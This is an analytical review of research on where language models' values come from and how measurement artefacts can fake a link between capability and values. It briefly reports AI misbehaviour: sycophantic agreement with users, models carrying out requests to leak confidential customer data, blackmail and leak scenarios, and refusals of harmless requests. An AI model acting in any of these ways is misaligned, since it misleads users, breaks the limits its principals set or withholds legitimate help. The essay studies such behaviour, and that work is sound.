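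*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by collecting free-text answers to 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its judgements and found 92% agreement. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains machine-written tasks and answers. People normally use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, not to teach it values.

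The two datasets nevertheless had different effects. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its average probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and of a supportive answer by 15. These shifts matched the answers in the datasets. Of those the researchers sampled, 72.3% of the WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues found no drop in scores on MMLU or the other standard benchmarks they ran.

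This is the best evidence for the view, because the base model stayed the same, the data were ordinary and the answers were free text. It is still indirect evidence about the nurse, because the models had at most 8 billion parameters and immigration is a political topic.

Preference optimisation on two popular datasets changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal. That seems too strong, since the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and by 27 with SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. They attribute the small effects to the data, in which the better and worse answers usually differed more in style than in stance. To test this explanation, they made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, the probability of a supportive answer on immigration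 rose by 53 points with DPO, 15 with SimPO and 0 with PPO.

Supervised fine-tuning also seems to matter most in some large commercial models. In an informal research update from 2026, Google DeepMind compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on tests of refusals, cheating and difficult decisions. The team warns against applying this result to other developers' models, and the tests covered safety, not personal advice.

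Even if training data determines a model's values, developers may not be able to choose those values freely. A follow-up by Google DeepMind reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The training method also matters. Liu and colleagues tried to undo the party leanings of their 11 Llama models. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix brought all 11 back to equal agreement with both parties, but DPO on a balanced mix left their leanings nearly unchanged.

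### Claude's values in three models and 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, shows how much values differ between one company's released models. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. They drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

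The team started from the 3,307 values in Anthropic's earlier study and merged those with similar meanings by hand, which left 339. Claude then marked which of these appeared in each conversation. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that a model wouldn't look warm merely because people brought it more personal problems. Finally, they looked for values that tend to occur together and summarised the patterns in four axes.

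- Deference against caution: going along with what the user wants, or guarding against risk and harm.
- Warmth against rigor: encouragement and care, or accuracy and precision.
- Depth against brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candor against execution: admitting uncertainty, or delivering a polished and confident result.

Each model's position is its average over all its conversations. The unit is the standard deviation across conversations, and zero is the average of the whole sample.

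| Model | Deference against caution | Warmth against rigor | Depth against brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14 towards deference | 0.17 towards warmth | 0.14 towards brevity |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.09 towards deference | 0.10 towards rigor | 0.08 towards brevity |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.24 towards caution | towards rigor, no figure given | 0.23 towards depth |

On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leaned towards candor, more often warning people about risks they hadn't asked about and challenging false assumptions. Opus 4.6 leaned towards execution and got straight to the point. Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to joke, offer comfort and praise the user's ideas.

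The two Opus models are therefore 0.33 standard deviations apart on deference and caution. If both sets of conversations follow bell curves with the usual spread, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The three models' squared positions on this axis average 0.028, so differences between the models account for only about 3% of the variation between conversations. A user might notice the difference over many conversations but would struggle to identify the model from a single conversation.

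The four axes together capture 15% of the variation in values. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, this is a share of the variation that remained, presumably after the adjustments for topic, task and user. A single number captured 71% of the variation in Ren and colleagues' table of benchmark scores, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 15% describes differences between single conversations and the 71% describes differences between models' overall scores. Still, most of the variation in Claude's values lies outside the four axes, and a model could change a lot on one value without moving much along any of them.

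Values also varied with language. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigor in English and Russian. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different ideas of how good it is. A model's capability score can't predict a difference between two conversations with the same model. The variation fits the idea that values come from the training text in each language, but Anthropic doesn't yet know which properties of the data are responsible, and Claude's knowledge also differs between languages.

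None of the four axes measures liberty against collective welfare. Deference comes closest, since it includes respect for a person's preferences, but a deferential model's answer to the nurse would be to go if she sounded eager and to stay if she sounded guilty. Caution could also lead to either answer, because both leaving a sick father and giving up a career carry risks.

### Differences between developers

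Anthropic's study can't show whether other companies' models have different values. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, compared twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. One request was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than rich urban ones. Claude Opus 4's response strongly favored the lower price, while GPT-4.1's response emphasized profit.

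The researchers scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposed to a value) to 6 (strongly in favour of it). At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 of the requests. On more than 70,000, the gap was much wider, with some models' answers favouring a value and others' opposing it.

In the cases with the most disagreement, the priority given to some values clearly varied by developer. Claude models put ethical responsibility first more often than the others did, OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok more often stressed emotional connection. But Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern for business effectiveness, personal growth and wellbeing, or social equity and justice. That is a problem for the view, because personal growth and social justice are closer to the nurse's dilemma than efficiency is, so knowing the developer might not help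 much in predicting the advice she would get.

The study also suggests why developers' influence may be uneven. Companies write specifications that describe how their models should behave, then train the models to follow them. When two principles in a specification conflict, training gives mixed signals. All five OpenAI models in the study broke OpenAI's specification 5 to 13 times as often on requests where models disagreed strongly, and they seemed to take sides arbitrarily. A specification that told the model to respect people's choices and to consider everyone affected would also leave the nurse's question open. The results may be biased towards Anthropic, since the list of values came from conversations with its model Claude, and Claude models did most of the scoring.

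Models from different developers differ more clearly in how they weigh rules against consequences. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, a 2026 test by Benedict Brady with 100 scenarios. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Three models graded the answers by majority vote. Claude models from version 4.5 on were the most duty-based, and Opus 4.7 carried out 24% of the requests that would break a duty-based principle. Grok 4.2 was the most outcome-based of the leading models and carried out requests that others refused.

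Samway and colleagues' results on trolley problems suggested that stronger models lean towards duty in some cases and outcomes in others. In Philosophy Bench, strong models from different companies were at opposite ends of the scale on the same scenarios, which capability alone doesn't easily explain. Claude's result also matches a documented choice by Anthropic. Claude differed most from the other models on honesty, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets standards of honesty well above ordinary human ones. However, the scenarios mostly test whether a model will carry out a questionable order, such as leaking customer data, and this doesn't show what it would advise on a personal decision, such as whether a daughter should move abroad.

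The Economist's survey, published in June 2026, shows that models from one developer can also differ widely. The magazine gave 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey and placed them on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from "survival" (economic security and safety) to "self-expression" (personal freedom). According to Why Evolution Is True, most models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, more so than the countries that share those leanings. Grok was high on self-expression but more traditional than nearly every country.

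*AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's account of the same results, reports that DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same Chinese company, were at opposite ends of the traditional-secular scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o was almost in the same place as DeepSeek R1. Tunguz attributes the first result to different post-training and the second to similar training data and labellers. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test either. If they are right, a company's name is a poor guide to how its models were trained, because its training choices can change completely between models. The traditional-secular scale concerns tradition and religion. On the scale more closely related to personal freedom, most models were on the same side, so the DeepSeek example doesn't show that a developer's models disagree about liberty.

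### American answers from Chinese models

If developers' choices set the values, Chinese and American models should differ, since the Chinese government requires models made there to reflect socialist values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten models from each country. One covered moral concerns such as loyalty, authority and care, and the other covered how justifiable 19 actions are, including divorce and euthanasia. They ran each questionnaire 20 times per model in each condition and compared the answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

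All the models answered more like the American respondents than the Chinese ones. On the 19 actions, the models' cosine similarity to the American respondents was 0.30 higher than to the Chinese respondents, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the gap did not differ significantly by the developer's country. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese narrowed the gap only slightly.

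These results are evidence against the view that developers' choices matter much, but they fit the view that data matters, because companies in both countries train on a lot of the same English text. They also give little support to the idea that models acquire these values as they become more capable, because fairly small and old models in the Chinese group, such as Baichuan2 13B and DeepSeek V2 Lite, leaned the same way as much stronger ones.

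Calling language models' values "American" may be too narrow. *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* (McIntyre, 2026) reports a study in which leading models matched Canadian public opinion more closely than American opinion on a range of questions. A comparison of only two countries can't show which country's opinion the models match most closely.

The shared leaning may not extend to every value either. Haslett and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Liu and others in which two American models gave individualist answers and two Chinese models gave collectivist ones. That comparison is closer to the nurse's question than the two questionnaires are, but it covered only four models, all of them now old. An interview from the Smith School of Business describes a different split among models from early 2025. Mistral from France, DeepSeek from China and Claude from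 the United States stressed following rules, while others stressed self-direction, so the models didn't divide by country.

Values can also pass from one company's model to another's when a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that their Llama models became neutral when trained on WildChat because GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers, tended to be neutral itself. Liu, Xu and colleagues had Llama models with opposite leanings answer common-sense, knowledge and mathematics questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models moved towards their teachers' opinions even though the data contained no opinion questions. But on questions that the teachers' training had covered, the gaps between the smaller models averaged only 1.5 to 5.6 percentage points, compared with 63 between the teachers. On these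 figures, distillation on ordinary tasks could explain only a little of the resemblance between companies' models.

Models from different developers may even agree on a trade-off similar to the one between liberty and welfare. In a small exploratory test, *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) found that models generally accepted futures in which people hand decisions over to AI systems, as long as people's welfare improved enough. The models differed in how large a gain they required, and they disagreed more sharply about human authority. Shared data could produce this agreement, but so could capability, since the models may all have reasoned their way to the same answer. The test also differs from the nurse's case, because its questions were about AI systems taking over humanity's decisions, whereas the nurse would be giving up her own plans for her parents' sake.

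### Capability and post-training change together

Comparing two releases can't easily separate the effects of capability from those of training, because a developer usually changes both. Opus 4.7 may be more cautious than Opus 4.6 because Anthropic trained it to be, or because a more capable model detects more risks. Anthropic thinks its decisions about Claude's character probably contribute to these differences, but it hasn't traced the differences to their causes.

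More releases don't help separate the effects of capability and post-training if both keep changing together. Suppose four successive models score 100, 110, 120 and 130 for capability, their answers favour personal freedom in 50%, 54%, 58% and 62% of dilemmas, and the developer revises its post-training before each new release. If each point of capability adds b percentage points to that share and each revision adds c, every b and c for which 10b + c = 4 fits the results equally well. The whole trend could therefore come from capability (b = 0.4 and c = 0) or from post-training (b = 0 and c = 4).

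Comparing different companies' models at the same date has a different weakness. The leading models in Philosophy Bench probably have fairly similar capability scores, so comparing them can't reveal much about the effect of capability. Their values still differ, which shows that something besides capability affects values. But capability could still have an effect over a wider range, such as between a small open model from 2024 and a leading model today.

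Experiments on a single base model avoid both problems and show that data can change values without much change in scores. They don't show that data caused the differences between the models people use, and they don't rule out that capability affects how a model responds to its data. When Liu, Xu and colleagues trained models to reason before answering, the models' agreement with each group stayed close to that group's share of the training examples. Models that answered directly exaggerated the majority's share. Reasoning also tends to raise benchmark scores. Two models could therefore learn from the same 70 examples in favour of leaving and 30 in favour of staying, and the weaker one might tell nurses to leave far more often than the stronger one.

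## The view that the correlation comes from the way values are tested

Benchmark scores can correlate with measured values even if every model has the same values. Suppose a researcher gives two models 200 dilemmas like the nurse's and makes them answer "go" or "stay". The strong model answers "go" in 77% of them and the weak one in 56%, so the strong model appears to favour personal freedom more. But the weak model may have the same leaning but not understand many of the questions. It would then often pick an answer almost at random, which would pull its total towards 50%.

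### How random answers can look like a change in values

Let q be the probability that a model answers a question by its content. The rest of the time, it picks an option at random. Let T be its true position, which here means only the average position it would have if it always answered by content. If random answers average to 0, the centre of the scale, the model's expected position on the test is

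q × T + (1 − q) × 0 = qT

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire that researchers often give to language models. It gives scores from −10 to +10 on an economic scale (left to right) and a social scale (libertarian to authoritarian). Rozado (2024) found in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* that 24 models averaged −3.69 on the economic scale and −4.19 on the social scale, so a true position of −4 is realistic.

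The table shows three models that have this position and differ only in q. It assumes that each would answer "go" in 80% of the dilemmas and score 90% on a four-option benchmark if it never answered at random.

| q | Position on the test | "Go" answers | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 56% | 38% |
| 0.5 | −2.0 | 65% | 57.5% |
| 0.9 | −3.6 | 77% | 83.5% |

Greater capability has only reduced random answering, but this makes the models seem to move away from the centre and towards personal freedom. The correlation between benchmark scores and "go" answers is exactly 1 because both rise linearly with q.

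A researcher can estimate q by asking each two-option question twice. If a model always gives the same answer when it answers by content, its two answers agree with probability (1 + q²)/2, which is 52%, 62.5% and 90.5% for the three models. Dividing the observed position by q then recovers T, but it also magnifies any other error, by a factor of five when q is 0.2.

Some of the evidence that values change with capability fits this explanation well. Mazeika and colleagues found that stronger models were less likely to make circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, as we would expect if q rises with capability. A sceptic can therefore accept that stronger models are more coherent and use this to explain an apparent shift towards particular values. Takemoto's finding that larger models come closer to the human average on self-driving car dilemmas could have the same explanation.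 A model that chose at random would show no preference for saving the young or the law-abiding, so its choices would differ from those of people who have such preferences.

### Habits of picking one option

Weak models also have response biases, such as choosing whichever option comes first. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, on topics such as sex and health insurance. With the options in their usual order, larger models spread their answers more evenly, whatever the question. This trend disappeared among the base models when the researchers averaged over different orders, and all of them gave nearly even answers. The smaller ones had mostly been choosing whichever option was labeled "A".

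In this case, the test clearly produced the trend with model size. However, a language model has no sex or health insurance, so the questions gave it little to respond to. Models trained to follow instructions also varied their answers more from question to question. The result shows that a test can produce such a trend, but not that this explains trends in moral or political answers.

A habit can pull a model's score past the centre to the opposite side. If the habit alone would produce a score of B, the model's expected score is qT + (1 − q)B. Debevc and colleagues calculate that always choosing the first option on the Political Compass Test, "strongly disagree", gives about 0 on the economic scale but +4.36 on the social one. With that habit and a true position of −4 on the social scale, the three models in the table would score +2.7, +0.2 and −3.2. The weakest model would look authoritarian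 and the strongest libertarian, even though they would agree whenever they answered by content.

Larger models usually have weaker habits of this kind. *RBCorr* (2026) reports that larger versions of a model, and versions trained to follow instructions, tend to spread their choices more evenly over the answer labels. One exception is Gemma 3 27B, a fairly large model, which had the strongest preference for option "1" on questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

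Reordering the options doesn't remove a model's habit of always giving the same substantive answer. A model that answers "go" to every dilemma would pass any check for consistent answers, and would look like an extreme defender of personal freedom. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with R-Judge, which tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other AI systems' actions. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, even though all five distinguished safe from unsafe records to some extent.

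### The Political Compass Test in 300 versions

The most detailed evidence for the sceptical view comes from Debevc and colleagues' study of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. The researchers worked out the secret scoring formula of the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They submitted 372 sets of random answers to the test's website, fitted a formula to the scores for 322 of them, and used it to predict the scores for the other 50, with a typical error of about 0.003 points.

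The reconstruction shows that 18 propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Agreement moves the economic score left on half of the 18 propositions and right on the other half, so the effects of giving the same answer to all 18 cancel out. Agreement moves the social score one way on 31 propositions and the other way on 12, which is why habitually choosing "strongly disagree" produces such a large social score.

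Random answers give an average score of zero, but the score from a single run can be far from zero. The variances that Debevc and colleagues report imply a standard deviation for one random run of about 2 points on the economic scale and 1.2 on the social scale. A model that answered at random could easily score 2 points left of zero on the economic scale.

To average out such noise, the team tested each model with 300 combinations of settings and recorded the probability it assigned to each option instead of sampling one answer. Each combination used one of four arrangements of the options and their labels, so random guessing would average to the centre, as would a preference for the first position or for one label.

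On the economic scale, Gemma 3 12B was at −2.73, while the smallest models were near the centre. To check whether the small models were moderate, Debevc and colleagues looked at each model's most likely answer to every proposition. Gemma 3 1B chose a "strongly" option for 79% of the economic propositions and 78% of the social ones. A moderate would presumably choose the milder options, so this model was near the centre because its strong answers cancelled out.

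They then counted how many answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction, where chance is 50%, both by default and after telling the models to answer as a libertarian leftist. The table gives the results by model size. The last two columns are a rough calculation from those results, which assumes that a model playing the role would give a libertarian answer to every social proposition it answered based on its content.

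| Model | Economic, default | Social, default | Social, in the role | Estimated q | Social default, corrected for random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | no estimate possible |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% | 63% | 0.26 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 65% | 89% | 0.78 | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 70% | 94% | 0.88 | 73% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 55% | 63% | 0.26 | 69% |
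| Qwen 3 8B | 59% | 60% | 72% | 0.44 | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 65% | 64% | 82% | 0.64 | 72% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 69% | 89% | 0.78 | 74% |

The default answers become more libertarian with size in both families, but the corrected figures stay between 69% and 77% and show no trend, so random answering could account for the whole relation between size and social position. The same calculation on the economic answers gives 70% to 95%, with no steady rise with size in either family, although the figure rises from 70% for Gemma 3 12B to 81% for Gemma 3 27B. The estimates for the smallest models are very unreliable because q is so low.

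The correction relies on the strong assumption that a model that understands a proposition can also answer it in an assigned role. A small model might understand a proposition about censorship but be unable to keep to the role, which would make the estimate of q too low and the corrected figure too high. Still, Gemma 3 1B answered at chance level in every role the team assigned. A model that really held centrist views and understood the questions should have been able to change its answers in at least some of those roles.

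### Wording, answer format and reasoning

The way a question is put can also change a capable model's answers. In Debevc and colleagues' study, changing the language often shifted a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and the size of the shift didn't depend in any simple way on how widely used the language was. The phrasing of the instructions, the symbols for the answers and the order of the options also had some effect. Reminding the models that they were taking a political test usually moved them slightly towards the centre. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, also found strong effects of wording.

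The shift was larger when models could write before choosing. In a second procedure, run only in English, the model wrote a free answer to each proposition and then picked the option that best matched it. Compared with direct choices, Qwen models that reasoned first were 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian, but this comparison uses only 12 matching combinations of settings per model. Turning reasoning on and off within the written procedure made a smaller difference, 0.33 points to the left, with no consistent change on the social scale. The two modes also used different settings for generating text.

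These shifts could create a correlation in a study that let strong models reason before answering but made weak ones answer at once, because part of the difference between the models would come from the procedure. Letting every model write freely wouldn't remove all the noise. When models had stated a clear position in their text, the option they picked matched it 95.0% of the time overall, but only 75.3% for Gemma 3 1B.

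Studies of language models' values often use fixed options. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 articles that had given the Political Compass Test to language models and found that ten used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the test's four answers. One of the 12 articles tried six paraphrases of each question and found that GPT-3.5 gave the most stable answers and the much older GPT-2 the least stable.

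### Knowing what people value and favouring it

A correlation can also appear because a test with "ethics" in its name measures knowledge. A more capable model is more likely to answer correctly if the nurse asks whether most people in her parents' village would blame her for leaving. Whether she should leave has no correct answer, and a model that described the village's expectations perfectly could still advise her to go.

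Ren and colleagues documented this difference in 2024. They ranked their 26 chat models by capability score and by result on each safety test, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They scored every test so that a higher result meant safer behaviour.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises common moral judgements about everyday situations | 0.82 |
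| MACHIAVELLI | The model avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | The model doesn't repeat the answer that the user prefers | −0.67 |

The ETHICS correlation is as high as those between many tests of ordinary knowledge and reasoning. It ranged from 0.39 for questions about duties to 0.75 for questions about which situation is more pleasant or useful. The MACHIAVELLI scores differed little between models, so that correlation reflects the ranking of models with similar scores.

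On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, the correlation between scores and capability depended on the kind of question. It was 0.77 when the text stated the answer and −0.37 when the text left the answer open and the model had to avoid relying on a stereotype. Both kinds of question covered the same topics, but only the first tested whether a model could find the answer in the text.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) confirmed the point in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using newer data on 53 models and 56 benchmarks. The models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ was more similar to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. This matters outside research because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish when they release a model.

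Ren and colleagues distinguish knowledge from "propensities", meaning how a model tends to behave, but they warn against assuming that propensities never correlate with capability. In their own sycophancy results, stronger models agreed with users more. Random answering may also partly explain this. A weak model that can't connect a user's stated politics with the options will choose the flattering one only by chance, while a stronger model can work out which one the user wants.

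Later studies of behaviour give mixed results. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation across 21 models of −0.44 between a combined knowledge score and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe choices and Arena ratings. A preference can evidently rise with capability, fall with it or be unrelated to it.

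Scores on tests of moral thinking don't always rise with capability. *MoReBench* (2025) scored how well leading reasoning models worked through moral problems. These scores' correlations with Arena ratings, Humanity's Last Exam and tests of mathematics and coding ranged from −0.115 to 0.429. However, the models were all strong, and a narrow range of capability tends to lower a correlation. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that some smaller models do well under test conditions that suit them, so their low scores elsewhere may partly reflect how researchers posed the questions.

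Combining such tests into one "values score" would make the problem worse, because an average over unlike tests could rise with capability simply because one of them measures knowledge. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. Scores on one test moved in the opposite direction to scores on others in its group, because it penalised models for refusing harmless requests.

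### Small samples and shared formats

Some correlations may be due to chance. Among their first seven models, Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between correctly recognising safe behaviour on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on another test. This looked like a trade-off, in which models that refused more harmful tasks also tended to mistake safe behaviour for unsafe. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

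This is a serious concern for studies of political values. Exler and colleagues found that larger models lean further left, but they tested only seven models. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) also tested seven in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, and found that the larger ones were more libertarian and further left. The two studies together are better evidence than one, but both included Llama 3 models, so they aren't fully independent.

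A shared format can also make two tests agree. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same type of task or scoring sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. If a study measures both capability and values with multiple-choice questions, a model that handles that format well may score high on both. Free-text dilemmas would reduce this problem, but they would require judgements about how to label the answers.

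### What random answering cannot explain

Multiplying a negative position by any q between 0 and 1 gives another negative position. Random answering can therefore bring a libertarian model closer to the centre but can't make it authoritarian. Suppose small models sided with family duty and large ones with personal freedom, and the researchers had balanced the order of the options and the wording of the questions. Something other than random answering would then have to explain the difference.

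The nearest example comes from Gurgurov and colleagues. Aya Expanse 8B was clearly on the authoritarian right when it answered in Turkish, while the 32B version was closer to the centre. Random answering wouldn't produce that pattern. But the researchers always listed the options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and a habit of picking from one end of the list could explain the authoritarian result, though not the right-wing one, because identical answers cancel out on the economic scale. The model's Turkish training data may have mattered, or the translation may have changed what the propositions meant.

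Random answers also can't explain why models lean the same way on different questionnaires. Rozado's 24 models averaged left of centre on the Political Compass Test, the Political Spectrum Quiz, the Political Coordinates Test and Eysenck's Political Test. This is good evidence that the lean in the answers is real, but it doesn't show that the lean grows with capability.

The explanation also becomes weaker as models improve. If every model in a study has a q of at least 0.9 and a true position of −4, their expected positions can differ by at most 0.4 points. A wider spread among models that all answer consistently must have another source. In the role-play test *PoliticsBench*, for example, seven models were on the liberal side and Grok was on the conservative side. Less random answering can't put models on opposite sides. The difference may still be unrelated to capability, since a developer's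 choices could explain it.

Sceptics can attribute some of Samway and colleagues' trolley-problem results to random answers from weaker models. Stronger models gave more duty-based reasons when the groups were equal in size and more outcome-based reasons when one group was larger. This pattern would appear if all the models favoured duty-based reasons in the first case and outcome-based reasons in the second, and weaker models answered randomly more often. However, the models had to write out their reasons, and even a weak model's written reasons are unlikely to be random in the way that a choice between "A" and "B" can be.

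The same difficulty arises with the nurse's question. A weak model that doesn't follow the details of her situation will probably still lean towards one kind of advice. It may tell nearly everyone to follow their own dreams, and researchers couldn't remove that habit by reordering the options, because her question has none. A researcher could call the habit a failure of understanding rather than a value, but the nurse would still receive the advice, and it would count as favouring her freedom under the definition of an expressed value.

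## What models advise when personal freedom conflicts with obligations to others

A benchmark score can predict how models weigh liberty against collective welfare only if their advice differs by more than the measurement noise and falls roughly on one scale. On such a scale, a model that favours freedom in one case tends to favour it in others. Otherwise there are several leanings to predict, and the score might be related to only some of them.

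### An audit of advice in ten countries

The most direct evidence about such advice comes from *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) by Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher working alone. The study put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and let them answer freely. In one, a student hates the degree that their parents borrowed money to pay for. In another, a husband expects his wife to give up her career. In the dilemma closest to the nurse's, an eldest child gets a job offer abroad while their ageing parents need regular support.

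The audit covered users from Brazil, China, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Russia, South Korea and the United States. For every country except the US, each model answered each dilemma in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence naming the user's country, and in English with the same sentence. This produced 810 answers, and a plain English version representing the US added 30.

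Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the answer's score is the average of their ratings. To compare the advice with local opinion, Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to a World Values Survey question and converted each country's average answer to the same scale, which gives the anchor. The gap is the score minus the anchor, so a positive gap means the advice is more individualist than the country's average survey answer.

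In the eldest child's dilemma for a user from India, the prompt describes the job offer, the parents' needs and the community's view that the eldest has a duty to stay, then names the country and asks what to do. Suppose a model advises taking the job, sending money home and visiting often. If Llama scores this advice 4 and DeepSeek scores it 3 (both scores are invented), the answer's score is their average, 3.5. India's anchor for this dilemma is 2.56, so the gap is 3.5 − 2.56 = +0.94. The same answer would have a gap of +1.89 for a user from Nigeria, where the anchor is 1.61, and −1.50 for a user from Germany, where it is 5.00.

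Across all 840 answers, the average gap was +0.76. It was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. The table shows five of the dilemmas. Its last column gives the score of the advice, which is the gap plus the average anchor.

| Dilemma | Average gap | Average score of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wife's career after marriage | +1.85 | 4.3 |
| Arranged marriage | +1.78 | 4.2 |
| Unhappy marriage | +1.44 | 3.9 |
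| Religious event or career | −0.04 | 3.2 |
| Challenging a manager | −0.26 | 3.1 |

The advice on marriage and women's careers was strongly individualist by either measure. The audit calls the workplace advice deferential because it scored below the anchor and tended to recommend caution over speaking up, but the score, 3.1, was close to balanced. The employee in the prompt also says that objecting could seriously damage their career, so caution may serve the employee's own interests as much as the manager's authority.

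### Problems with the survey comparison

The audit's anchors are seriously flawed because four of the five survey question numbers it gives belong to different questions in the World Values Survey's master questionnaire.

| Question | Topic according to the audit | What the survey asks |
|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in the person's life |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
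| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Q71 | Authority | How much confidence the person has in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | How much confidence the person has in universities |

The data files use the same question numbers. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a catalogue entry for the American file, lists Q71 as confidence in the government, and IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) lists Q75 in the German file as confidence in universities. The anchors suggest that the audit used the wrong data, though it may only have printed the wrong numbers. On Q71, China is at the collectivist end with 1.00 and Mexico is at the other end with 5.00, which looks much more like trust in government than deference to a boss.

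If so, the audit judged advice to an eldest child against opinions about female executives. Q38, which asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, would have been a far better question to use. Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o independently match the dilemmas to the survey topics, with substantial agreement, but that check wouldn't necessarily reveal that a topic has the wrong question number.

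The scale is also doubtful. According to the audit, 1 and 5 are the ends of each question's answer scale, but then China could score 1.00 only if every Chinese respondent had given the same extreme answer. More likely, the calculation stretched the differences between countries to fill the scale, which would make the size of a gap depend on which countries were compared.

The finding about Japan is weak. Japan was the only country with a negative average gap (−0.43), and the audit concludes that models rely on an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. But the advice to Japanese users averaged about 3.7, on the individualist side of balanced. The gap is negative because Japan's anchors are so high, including 5.00 for both marriage dilemmas, apparently because of the question about respect for authority. The advice to Indian users had the lowest average of any country, 3.0, which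 is almost exactly balanced. The audit names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but its tables imply gaps of about +1.2 for both Russia and China, compared with +0.82 for India.

The anchors don't affect the advice's scores, and they don't affect the differences between models because all three share the same anchors. The average score was 3.8. DeepSeek-V3 also scored autonomy separately, and the models averaged between 4.37 and 4.64 out of 5. These results are still good evidence that the three models leaned towards personal choice in these dilemmas.

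### Judges, prompts and the number of models

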